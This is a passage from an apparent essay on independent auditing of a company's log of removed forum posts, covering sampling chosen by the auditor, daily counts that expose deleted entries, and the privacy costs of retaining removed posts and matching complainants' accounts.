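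Letting outsiders inspect the log would give them better evidence if they choose the sample themselves. A company that picks which 200 removals to show an auditor can pick harmless ones. It could also delete entries from the log before the inspection. If the company gave the auditor a count of posts and removals each day, any entries missing later would be obvious. The auditor could then publish survival rates for different kinds of post without publishing the posts.

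All of this requires keeping material that someone had a reason to remove. Removed posts may contain email addresses, account details, accusations against named people or descriptions of a mental health crisis. Some authors will have asked for the removal themselves. Companies may not be allowed to keep certain illegal material. The developer can limit the harm by restricting who can open the archive, deleting personal details early and erasing the rest after a set date. But deleting personal details can also remove evidence of a fault, because the prompt that exposed it may be the same text that identifies the user.

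Matching forum accounts to product accounts, support tickets or usage logs is more intrusive than keeping a removed post. People who complain under a pseudonym may not expect the company to look up their conversations, and some would stop posting if they knew. A developer can avoid most of this intrusion by matching faults rather than people in capture-recapture, and by asking permission before opening a complainant's sessions. An outside auditor can calculate a survival rate without knowing who wrote the posts, so the company can remove usernames before the inspection.
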